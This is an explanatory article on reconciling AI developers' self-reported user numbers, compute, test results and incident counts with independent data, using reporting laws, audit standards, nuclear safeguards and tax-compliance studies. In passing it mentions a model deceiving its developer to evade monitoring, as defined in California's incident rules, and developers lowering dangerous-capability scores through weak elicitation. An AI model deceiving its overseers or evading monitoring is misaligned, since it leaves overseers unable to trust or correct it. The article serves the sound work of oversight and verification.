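# Checking AI developers' self-reported figures against independent data

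## What AI developers report about themselves and how outsiders can check it

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reports on its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union in the six months to 30 September 2026. Apple and Google, whose app stores distribute ChatGPT to phones, keep their own records of how many European devices have installed it.

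AI developers publish or file many self-reports, which are figures or statements about their own models, users or operations. An outsider can test a self-report if there is an independent data stream, meaning data on the same quantity that the developer does not produce and cannot easily alter. Reconciliation means comparing the two records and explaining any difference, as an accountant does with a firm's ledger and its bank statement.

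Explaining why two figures differ usually takes longer than comparing them. Some people use ChatGPT in a browser and never install the app, and others install it and never run a search, so Apple's and Google's counts could differ widely from OpenAI's figure even if no company misstated anything. A figure's reporting boundary is the set of products, subsidiaries, sites and dates it covers, and two figures with different boundaries need adjusting before a gap between them means much. OpenAI itself warns that its figure of 185.6 million "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes" than legal compliance.

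### The five kinds of figure

Developers report user numbers, users' ages, computing power ("compute"), test results and counts of safety incidents. The law requires only some of these reports, and some of the required ones go to an authority and are never made public.

| Figure | Who asks for it | Duty or choice | Outside data that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User numbers | Investors, advertisers, customers, the EU | A duty for search engines and online platforms in the EU, mostly a choice elsewhere | App-store and web-traffic estimates, surveys |
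| User ages | Parents, child-safety regulators, legislators | Mostly a choice; none of the four laws described below calls for a published age breakdown | Surveys of children and parents |
| Compute | Investors, and regulators whose rules depend on it | Mostly a choice, though EU authorities can ask for a model's technical documentation | Satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, cloud bills |
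| Test results | Customers, researchers, California, the EU, New York from 2027 | A choice for ordinary benchmarks, a duty for assessments of the gravest risks | Repeat tests by outsiders |
| Incident counts | California, the EU, New York from 2027 | A duty for serious incidents, a choice for the rest | User reports, news reports, court filings |

### Reporting duties as of December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) Such a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving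 details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A developer whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish its framework for managing those risks and, roughly every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

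Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of these incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test built to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore accurately report zero incidents in a year when the press covered dozens of harms involving its chatbot.

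California exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the office will produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, so a journalist who knows of an incident will not be able to look up whether the developer reported it. The office may have both the developer's account of an incident and someone else's, because SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports through the same channel.

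New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align it with California's act, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same compute threshold as California's act and requires the same transparency reports and nearly the same summaries of internal risk. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours after the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and renew it every two years. New York's first aggregated incident report is due in 2028.

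Both states use compute to decide which developers the law covers, but neither requires developers to publish the figure. Each developer calculates its own compute and decides whether it exceeds the 10^26 threshold. California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem, since SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews these definitions each year, to aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

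The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Every provider must draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act explain that providers give the documentation to its AI Office or to national authorities only on request. If a model poses "systemic risk" through its capabilities or its effect on the market, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An amending act of July 2026 postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems but did not roll back any rules already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus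 on AI*.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds detail to the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), corresponds mainly to the four duties in Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act. Signatories submit a Safety and Security Model Report before they release a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report includes the risk analysis, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity. The law firm BCLP gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

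Of the four laws, only the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries in the EU, requires companies to publish user counts on a fixed schedule. Online platforms and search engines must state their average monthly active users in the EU at least once every six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains how to count, but two companies could follow the rules honestly and reach different totals. An active user of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees indexed results. The company should count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop only once where it can, but the DSA does not authorize it to track people for that purpose. It may subtract bots if it can identify them.

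ChatGPT falls under this duty because it searches the web. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", a class that starts at 45 million monthly users. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027 as the deadline for the heavier duties that follow, including annual independent audits. The evidence for the designation came from the companies themselves; Reuters' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules* reported that the three services had declared at least 45 million users. OpenAI's published figure stood at 159.1 million when Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, which points out that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users. It is therefore wrong to quote the figure as "ChatGPT's European users". The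 2023 guidance also says that the Commission may draw on "other available data" when it decides on a designation, so outside estimates of a user count have a recognised use for EU officials.

### Second-party records and direct measurement

A second-party record is one kept by the other side of a transaction. When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps a billing record. When the developer sells a subscription through a phone app, the app store logs the payment. A user may also save a copy of a conversation that went badly. The model for these records is the wage report an employer sends to the tax authority, which can compare it with what the worker declares.

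In direct measurement, outsiders observe for themselves what a developer has reported. For example, they can examine a satellite image of a data centre, rerun a benchmark on the public version of a model, or survey teenagers about which chatbots they use.

Cloud bills are exact, but each covers only transactions between one provider and one developer, and providers seldom have reason to share them. Analysts can use satellite images without the developer's permission, but they have to estimate power from the roofs and cooling equipment they see, then the number of chips from power, then FLOP from chips. Each step adds error.

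Outsiders cannot check some disclosures by measurement. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied laws that make developers describe their training data. They argue that there is an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and any mechanism that would make the disclosures accurate. Nobody can learn by querying a model whether the people in its training data gave consent, or whether the developer truthfully reported what it paid the workers who labelled the data. Shen and colleagues expect that any challenge may have to start with complaints from second parties, namely those workers, data vendors or consumers.

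In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit with inside access as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how compute is divided among uses. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

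Brundage and colleagues think public information is a poor substitute for audits. They write that it rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. That objection is fair for claims about safeguards or internal decisions, which may leave no trace outside the company, but it is weaker for quantities such as electricity use or the number of people who opened an app. Their own scale of audit levels also gives a reason to use outside data alongside audits, because at every level now feasible the auditor relies to some extent on what the company provides. A utility's meter readings don't depend on the company's disclosures. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, whereas meters and app stores keep recording.

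### How much of what developers publish can be checked

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how far readers can verify developers' claims from the documents alone. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was not fully described, or readers had no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

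Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rates 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale that follows OECD principles. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

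Both rubrics grade the support a document offers for its claims, so neither percentage is a rate of false claims. A true claim fails if the document states no method, and a false one with a full protocol passes until someone runs the test. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and even if its 61 claims had been drawn at random, sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere between roughly 13% and 33%. Mahule gives a narrower interval of 33.5% to 42.8%, but it does not account for whether another grader would have scored the claims the same way. Mahule's sample also mixes developers' own model cards with reports by outside testers at Stanford, so the 38.1% does not measure self-reports alone.

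For cross-checking, the most important condition in Chaudhury's test is that it considers only information released with the claim. A compute figure published without a method would fail the test, but an analyst with the data centre's electricity records might still be able to check it. Outside data can therefore help check some claims that can't be checked from the documents alone, but not claims that are too vague to compare with anything. Vague wording was one of the most common faults Chaudhury found.

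### Which way a false figure would lean

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition between companies may tempt developers to misrepresent their systems' performance or overstate their commitment to responsible AI, and that limited outside access makes this easier. They argue from incentives and do not count proven cases, but their argument implies that errors in self-reports will be systematically biased.

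Reported user numbers tend to skew upward because investors and advertisers pay for growth. Incident counts and figures for under-age users tend to skew downward. For test results, the direction depends on the test. A developer gains from a high score in mathematics or coding, but a high score on a test of help with biological weapons may oblige it, under its own safety framework, to add safeguards before release. It can get a low score on such a test without reporting anything false by putting little effort into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that draw out a model's best performance.

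A developer may have reason to overstate a figure to one audience and understate it to another. A service with 50 million European users has a reason to give investors a larger number and a reason to tell EU regulators 44 million, just under the Digital Services Act's threshold. OpenAI, at more than four times the threshold, has little to gain from understating its count. Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate training compute, since a huge training run makes good publicity but one above 10^26 operations brings legal duties in California.

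Understatement is hard to catch because it works by omission. Shen and colleagues point out that an outsider who does not know what to look for can hardly establish that a developer's list of training data is complete. Partial evidence can still refute a count that is too low. Suppose court filings and news reports establish nine incidents in a year that meet California's definition, and the state's summary of developers' reports shows six. Developers left out at least three incidents, however many others the outsider missed. Refuting an inflated count takes more, because someone who finds traces of 100 million users where a developer reports 150 million still has to show that the method would have detected the other 50 million if they existed.

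## How to compare a reported figure with an outside estimate

Comparing a self-report with an outside estimate takes seven steps.

1. Fix what the figure counts, in what unit, over which dates and within which reporting boundary.
2. Test whether the outside data stream is independent of the developer.
3. Convert both figures to one unit.
4. Estimate the error in each.
5. Set the tolerance, meaning the gap that measurement error alone could explain.
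6. Compare the two figures.
7. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, look for innocent explanations first.

### Definitions, dates and units

Facebook told advertisers how many people an advertisement could reach, but its estimate counted accounts. Accounts always outnumbered people, because businesses and clubs hold accounts, some people have several, and people and bots create fake ones. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms*, Judges Thomas and Forrest (2024) ruled on whether advertisers could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, as a group over the difference. Meta argued that the alleged misstatement was the size of the gap, which varied by advertiser. The majority held that the alleged misstatement was presenting a count of accounts as a count of people, whatever the size of the gap. The court let the claim for damages proceed as a class action and did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud. An analyst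 who compared Facebook's estimate with a survey of people would have found a gap even if Facebook had counted its accounts perfectly.

Chatbot user figures can also count the same person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause such duplicates.

Two numbers can also match by accident. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported a June 2026 estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's app had reached 1 billion monthly users. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that OpenAI's internal data put ChatGPT close to 1 billion weekly users in late July. A monthly count should be larger than a weekly one because it includes people who come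 only once or twice a month. But an app estimate leaves out people who use only the website, whom OpenAI presumably counts. These differences have opposite effects, and nobody can tell from the two totals whether they cancel out or one of the figures is wrong.

Two figures for the same computing hardware can differ by a factor of two because of how chip speeds are quoted or how chips are counted. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres, warns that Nvidia usually quotes chip speeds "with sparsity", which doubles the number that applies to most uses. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" also contains two B200 processors, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000.

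### Testing whether a stream is independent

The analyst needs to know who produces the data, who pays for it, and whether the developer can alter it. US auditors face similar questions. Their regulator, the PCAOB, says in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, that information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than information only from inside it. It also considers evidence that auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

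A cloud bill that the provider sends straight to a regulator is an outside record, but a copy forwarded by the developer may have been altered. Under the auditing standard, when a company passes on outside data electronically, auditors must find out how it received, stored and processed the data. They must also test the data for changes or test the company's controls over it. When the company hires an expert, auditors consider whether employment, ownership or other business ties let the company influence the expert's judgement. An analyst could ask the same question about a traffic-estimation firm whose largest customer is the developer.

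A stream can fail the test even if the developer never touches it, because whoever produced it may have started from the developer's number. The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, a 2024 proposal, would bar auditors from basing their own expectation on the company's figure, which is known as "circular auditing". Epoch AI faces this risk with compute because its sources include company statements, such as Elon Musk's posts about the data centres of his company xAI. An estimate that relies on those posts cannot be used to check them. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership also draw partly on its data-centre estimates, so it uses only the independent portions of the ownership data when it estimates data centres, to avoid circularity.

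### Four forms of comparison

If the developer and an outsider both hold records of the same events, the best method is to match the records one by one. Errors are small, and a mismatch points to a particular invoice or incident. Usually only a regulator or an auditor can get access to the records, but they can check a sample instead of every record. If 10 of a developer's 200 invoices are false, a random sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, although the checker still has to recognize it as false.

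Outsiders can often see only totals, such as a national user count. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total, but comparing totals can reveal a small bias that runs through every record. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore compare a nuclear plant operator's declared values with their own measurements item by item, and then test the overall difference (Burr, 2016). Each test raises an alarm at about three standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely measurements scatter). Suppose an operator overstates each of 100 items by one standard deviation. About 98 of them would pass individually, but the average gap would be ten times its own standard deviation, well above the alarm threshold, provided that the 100 measurement errors are independent.

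Some figures have an upper limit. In 2017 the analyst Brian Wieser noticed that Facebook was offering advertisers a reach of 41 million 18-to-24-year-olds in the United States. Meyer (2017), in *Facebook's Ad Metrics Come Under Scrutiny Yet Again*, reported that recent census data put the whole age group at 31 million. A census is precise enough to expose an excess of a third, but most outside estimates of Facebook's users would have been too rough. Meyer found similar excesses in Britain, but that comparison is weaker because it sets 2017 figures against a 2011 census.

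*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a limit of this kind for compute. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, let others verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. A cruder limit requires only a count of chips. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity, and counts each as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at full speed for 30 days would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, so a developer with no other chips could not have trained a model that required 10^26 operations in that month.

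An upper limit is the best test when the reported figure is near or above it, because the analyst does not have to estimate the true value. It is useless for figures well below the limit. For example, a service with 5 million young American users could report 10 million and still be far below the census total.

When two figures measure different things, an analyst can still compare their growth. OpenAI's weekly users and Sensor Tower's monthly app users should rise at similar rates, unless people move between the website and the app or change how often they use ChatGPT. Comparing growth can be a more precise test than comparing levels, because an error of the same percentage every quarter doesn't affect the growth rate. For the same reason, comparing growth won't reveal that a developer has always reported twice its true figure.

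### The decision rule

Outside estimates tend to be wrong by a factor, such as 20% too high, and not by a fixed number of users or chips. Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns factors into differences, so a report of twice the estimate and a report of half the estimate lie equally far from zero. The gap is

d = ln(report) − ln(estimate)

and the analyst flags the report if

|d| > 1.96 × √(r² + e²)

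where r and e are the standard deviations of the errors in the report and the estimate on the logarithmic scale. An error of 0.30 means that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 1.35 of the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the multiplier of 1.96 gives an honest report a 5% chance of a flag.

Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010) describe the same kind of test for laboratory measurements in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide*. They divide the difference between two results by its combined uncertainty, allowing for any error the results share, and compare the ratio with a threshold, conventionally 2. They say the choice of threshold is largely a matter of agreement, because whoever sets it has to accept the economic consequences.

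The best guide to an estimate's error is how close earlier estimates made the same way came to the true values, where those later became known. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of a data centre's power capacity for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, or a logarithmic error of about 0.26. If converting power into chips added an independent error of 0.15, the total would be 0.30, because the squares of independent errors add. Epoch AI tuned its model partly on the reference data it used to check the model, so the error at an unfamiliar site may be larger. Honest reports also contain some error, since developers round their figures and cannot remove every duplicate account.

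The analyst should decide how large a difference would require further investigation before comparing the two figures, since anyone who sees the difference first can choose a threshold that gives the result they want. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* reports that the regulator had observed auditors failing to set such a threshold.

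If the 'standard error, in natural logarithms, is 0.05 for the report and 0.30 for the estimate, the combined error is √(0.0025 + 0.09), or 0.304. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of 0.596, so the analyst flags a report only if it differs from the estimate by a factor of more than about 1.8. A developer that reports double its true figure creates an average gap of ln 2, or 0.693. Random error often brings that gap below the threshold, so the test detects a doubled figure only about 63% of the time, and a figure inflated by half about 27% of the time. More exact counting by developers would barely help, because the threshold would still be about 1.8 if the report had no error.

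A second independent stream with the same error of 0.30 helps much more. Averaging the two streams cuts the estimate's error to 0.21 and the threshold to about 1.5 times. The test then detects a doubled figure about 89% of the time.

That gain shrinks if the streams share errors, as two app-store estimates would if both firms bought data from the same panel of phones. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls only to about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of streams with that correlation would do no better than two independent ones. Burr also notes that inspectors cannot reduce a systematic error by taking more measurements.

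Outside estimates of training compute may all err in the same direction. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP. If outsiders do generally overestimate, averaging several of their estimates would have produced a more confident answer that was still too high. However, McCandlish's statement is itself a self-report, and a ceiling that covers only "most" models is hard for an analyst to test.

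### False alarms across many comparisons

A regulator watching 10 developers, each of which reports five figures every quarter, makes 200 comparisons a year. Even if every report were honest, a threshold that flags 5% of honest figures would produce about 10 flags. If 10 of the 200 figures were double the true value, a regulator with one stream of independent data would flag about six of them and nine or ten honest ones, so most of the flags would be false.

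False flags also tend to cluster. If a data stream consistently undercounts one developer's users, that developer may be flagged four quarters in a row, and the four flags together are hardly stronger evidence than the first.

Raising the multiplier above 1.96 removes false flags but lets more misreports through. The table uses the same errors as the worked example.

| Multiplier | False flags a year if all 200 reports are honest | Smallest gap flagged, one stream | Doubled figures caught, one stream | Doubled figures caught, two independent streams |
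|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 20 | 1.6 times | 74% | 94% |
| 1.96 | 10 | 1.8 times | 63% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 times | 24% | 57% |
| 3.66 | 0.05 | 3.0 times | 8% | 32% |

At a threshold of 3.66, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is about 5%, but with one stream a doubled figure goes unflagged 92% of the time. The best row depends on what happens after a flag. Ten mistaken letters a year politely asking developers how they counted may be tolerable, but ten mistaken public accusations would not be.

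A regulator could also test reports in two rounds, using a multiplier of 1.96 each time and getting a second independent stream only for reports that fail the first round. About one honest report would then fail both rounds every two years, and the regulator would catch about 39% of doubled figures. Averaging both streams from the start with a multiplier of 3 would catch 57% at about the same rate of false flags, but the regulator would need the second stream for all 200 figures instead of a dozen or so.

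Nuclear safeguards set a higher standard for detection. In Burr's example, a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a measurement error of no more than about 2.4 kilograms. With a single stream and an error of 0.30, the test for AI developers reaches a 95% chance of detection only when the reported figure is about three times the true one.

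Real false-alarm rates will probably be higher than the table's, which assumes normally distributed errors of known size. Kacker and colleagues warn against treating a stated uncertainty as only the random scatter of repeated measurements, since it also includes judgements about systematic effects. Outright mistakes are even harder to allow for. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. It had applied its cooling-tower model to equipment that turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

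### Explaining a gap, and what agreement proves

When a gap exceeds the tolerance, the analyst should first check their own work. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, a definition from the international chemistry body, gives a wrongly assessed uncertainty as one reason a measurement may not fit with others. The analyst should then check units, dates, the reporting boundary and any recent change in how the stream's maker collects data, before asking the developer how it counted.

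Facebook responded to the census comparison by telling Fortune that its estimates were "not designed to match population or census estimates". Marketing Dive reported two more specific explanations, that the data included travellers and that users stated their own ages. Those effects are real, but to explain the gap they would have had to add at least 10 million 18-to-24-year-olds, and more than that because some young residents did not use Facebook. Duplicate and fake accounts, which came up in the later lawsuit, could also have contributed. The comparison shows that 41 million was not a count of young adults living in the United States, but not how much of the excess came from each cause.

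If the gap is within the tolerance, the reported figure is consistent with the outside estimate, but it may still be wrong. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with its own results for one model from each of eight developers. It found no significant differences at the 5% level and suggested that systematic overstatement is rare. For GPT-5, OpenAI had published 85.7%, while Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Any published score up to about 88.8% would have fallen within the tolerance, so the comparison would probably have missed an overstatement of two or three points.

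Small overstatements might still show up when the differences are combined, as they can in nuclear inspections. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers themselves, and those seven averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. If the seven errors are independent, that is about one standard error of the average, so it is weak evidence of exaggeration. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its comparison would not reveal a systematic bias in its own method. If its test set-up gave every model a few points too many, a score that a developer had inflated by the same amount would match Epoch AI's exactly.

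## Records kept by a second party: the evidence from tax reporting

For decades, tax authorities have compared people's declarations with records kept by a second party, such as an employer's record of the wages it paid. Economists have studied how this comparison changes what people declare, and it works very well for wages but much less well for company profits. An employer knows exactly what it paid a worker, whereas an outside estimate of a developer's chips may be wrong by 30% or more.

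### How the matching works

In the United States, an employer reports each worker's annual wages on a form sent to both the worker and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Banks do the same for interest. *The Tax Information Gap at the Top* (Blank and Glogower, 2023) cites an IRS projection of about 3.9 billion such reports for 2021. When the worker files a return, the IRS uses software to match it to the reports by taxpayer number and sends a notice if the return leaves out reported income. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so most workers have paid before they file.

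A company has no employer to report its income, but its customers can report what they buy from it. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) describes this system in Ecuador, where a company that wants to deduct its purchases must list each supplier's tax number and the amount it bought. The seller may want to hide the sale, but the buyer wants it recorded because the deduction lowers its own tax. The tax authority adds up the purchases reported by all of a supplier's customers, and also uses card payments, customs data and bank records.

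The total is a minimum, because cash sales to the public usually leave no such record. A company that declares more may be honest, so the authority writes only to companies that declare less. One sample notice listed the authority's figure of $255,300 next to the $190,500 the company had declared.

### Misreporting rates in the United States

The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2022) estimates how much income people misreported in tax years 2014 to 2016, using audits of randomly selected returns. The misreported share was 1% for wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from. It was 6% for income such as interest and pensions, which payers report but do not generally withhold tax from, and 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as the profits of one-person businesses. (Blank and Glogower give 55% as the share reported correctly, but in the IRS's figures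 it is the share misreported.)

No newer measurement has replaced these rates. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) attributes $179 billion of unpaid tax to income with little or no outside reporting and $9 billion to wages, but it assumes people still misreported as they had in 2014 to 2016. An update planned for autumn 2025 was still overdue when Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, urged the agency to publish on schedule.

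The gap between 1% and 55% does not show how much outside reporting itself improves honesty, since wages and business profits differ in other ways. A wage earner copies one number from a form, while a shopkeeper must calculate profit from hundreds of sales and expenses. Omitting a small share of sales can also hide a much larger share of profit. A shop with $100,000 in sales and $80,000 in costs makes a $20,000 profit, so leaving out $11,000 of sales hides 11% of its revenue but 55% of its profit.

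The audits may exaggerate the contrast. The IRS does not audit a simple return that agrees with the outside reports and shows no other problems, even when it falls in the random sample, so a worker and an employer who agreed to understate wages could go unnoticed. For business income, the IRS adds an estimate of what its examiners missed. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that adjustment raised the estimate of unpaid tax on income from one-person businesses from $34 billion to $80 billion. IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether the adjustment was too large or too small. Without it, the 55% would fall to very roughly a third, still far above 1%, assuming that misreported income shrank in the same proportion as unpaid tax.

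### Evidence from Denmark, Chile and Brazil

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties also reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. The following year, the authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported.

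The experiment randomized audits and letters but not outside reporting, so the Danish gap between the two kinds of income has some of the same weaknesses as the American one. The response to the letters is more persuasive evidence. If people had been hiding income that their employers reported, the threat of an audit should have led them to declare some of it.

In *No Taxation without Information* (2015), Dina Pomeranz found a similar pattern among companies in Chile. The tax authority sent randomly chosen firms letters warning of closer scrutiny of their value-added tax. The letters had less effect on reported sales to other businesses, where the buyer keeps a record, than on reported sales to the public. In a second experiment, the authority told some small firms suspected of evasion that it would audit them, and their suppliers began paying more tax too. A firm that expects an audit has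 a reason to get its purchases on record, which exposes the supplier's sales.

Consumers usually have no tax reason to ask for a receipt, because they cannot deduct what they buy. The Brazilian state of São Paulo gave them a reason by offering tax rebates and lottery prizes to shoppers who asked for receipts with their taxpayer number. Shoppers could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not. Joana Naritomi's *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, which the scheme affected much less, and found that retailers' declared revenue rose. The state did not assign the scheme at random, so the result depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The result suggests that a government can pay a second party to keep a record it would not otherwise keep.

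### Ecuador's companies corrected one line and changed another

In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than outside records showed. It had never before used such records systematically on a large scale. Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's return before and after the notice. They had no randomized control group, but companies that received no notice almost never amended an old return, so the notices very probably caused the changes.

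Only 19%, 11% and 16% of companies amended their returns in the three rounds of notices. Some never saw the notice, since about 7% of the e-mails in two of the rounds bounced and others probably went to people who had left. The authority also had little power to punish companies that didn't respond. Under Ecuadorian law, it could prosecute a company for failing to amend only after delivering a written notice by hand, which was too expensive to do for thousands of companies. Companies with large gaps were about as likely to reply as companies with small ones.

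Among companies that did amend, the size of the change depended on whether the notice gave the authority's own figure for their revenue. In the two rounds where it did, 36% of amending companies raised their declared revenue to exactly that figure. Those that raised their declared revenue at all added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap between the two figures. In the other round, the notice said only that a gap existed. There, 6% matched the authority's figure, and the average increase was 36 cents per dollar.

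Companies therefore seem to have made larger corrections when they were told the authority's figure, although the authority had also changed how it selected companies between the rounds. Companies could also see from the figure how much they could still hide. It was only a minimum, so many of the companies that matched it exactly had probably earned more.

Companies also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Tax is due on profit, so they owed little extra tax. The average company that amended its return declared $86,036 more revenue and $80,184 more costs, and paid $1,851 more tax.

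Carrillo and colleagues calculate that two of the three rounds would have raised $193 million in tax if every company had declared the missing revenue and changed nothing else. The companies that amended their returns in those rounds accounted for about $23 million of that. All three rounds actually brought in about $2 million. The authority lost nearly nine-tenths of the possible tax because companies did not amend their returns, and more than nine-tenths of the rest because those that did also declared higher costs.

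Some of the added costs may have been real. Ecuador's tax officials looked at a company's profit rate when choosing whom to audit, and a profit of $100 looks more plausible on sales of $1,000 than on sales of $1 million. A company could therefore avoid attention by hiding both sales and genuine costs, and declare the costs only when it had to admit the sales. Forgetfulness is a weaker explanation, because 28% of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue. Companies most often raised the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably false.

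Without a full audit, the authority could not tell which costs were false. Suppliers' records covered only part of a company's costs, so a cost that no supplier had reported might be invented or real but unrecorded.

Weak enforcement in Ecuador is not the whole explanation, because Joel Slemrod and others found similar behavior among small businesses in the United States. After card processors began reporting each business's card receipts to the IRS, some businesses declared higher receipts but largely offset them with higher expenses, which nobody else reported. Carrillo and colleagues note that their own results are consistent with this finding.

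### Testing the conditions on AI developers

In tax reporting, second-party records work best when the second party gains nothing from lying, the two records share an identifier, the records cover nearly everything, and someone other than the taxpayer also records the other lines of the return. These conditions hold less well for AI developers than for wage earners.

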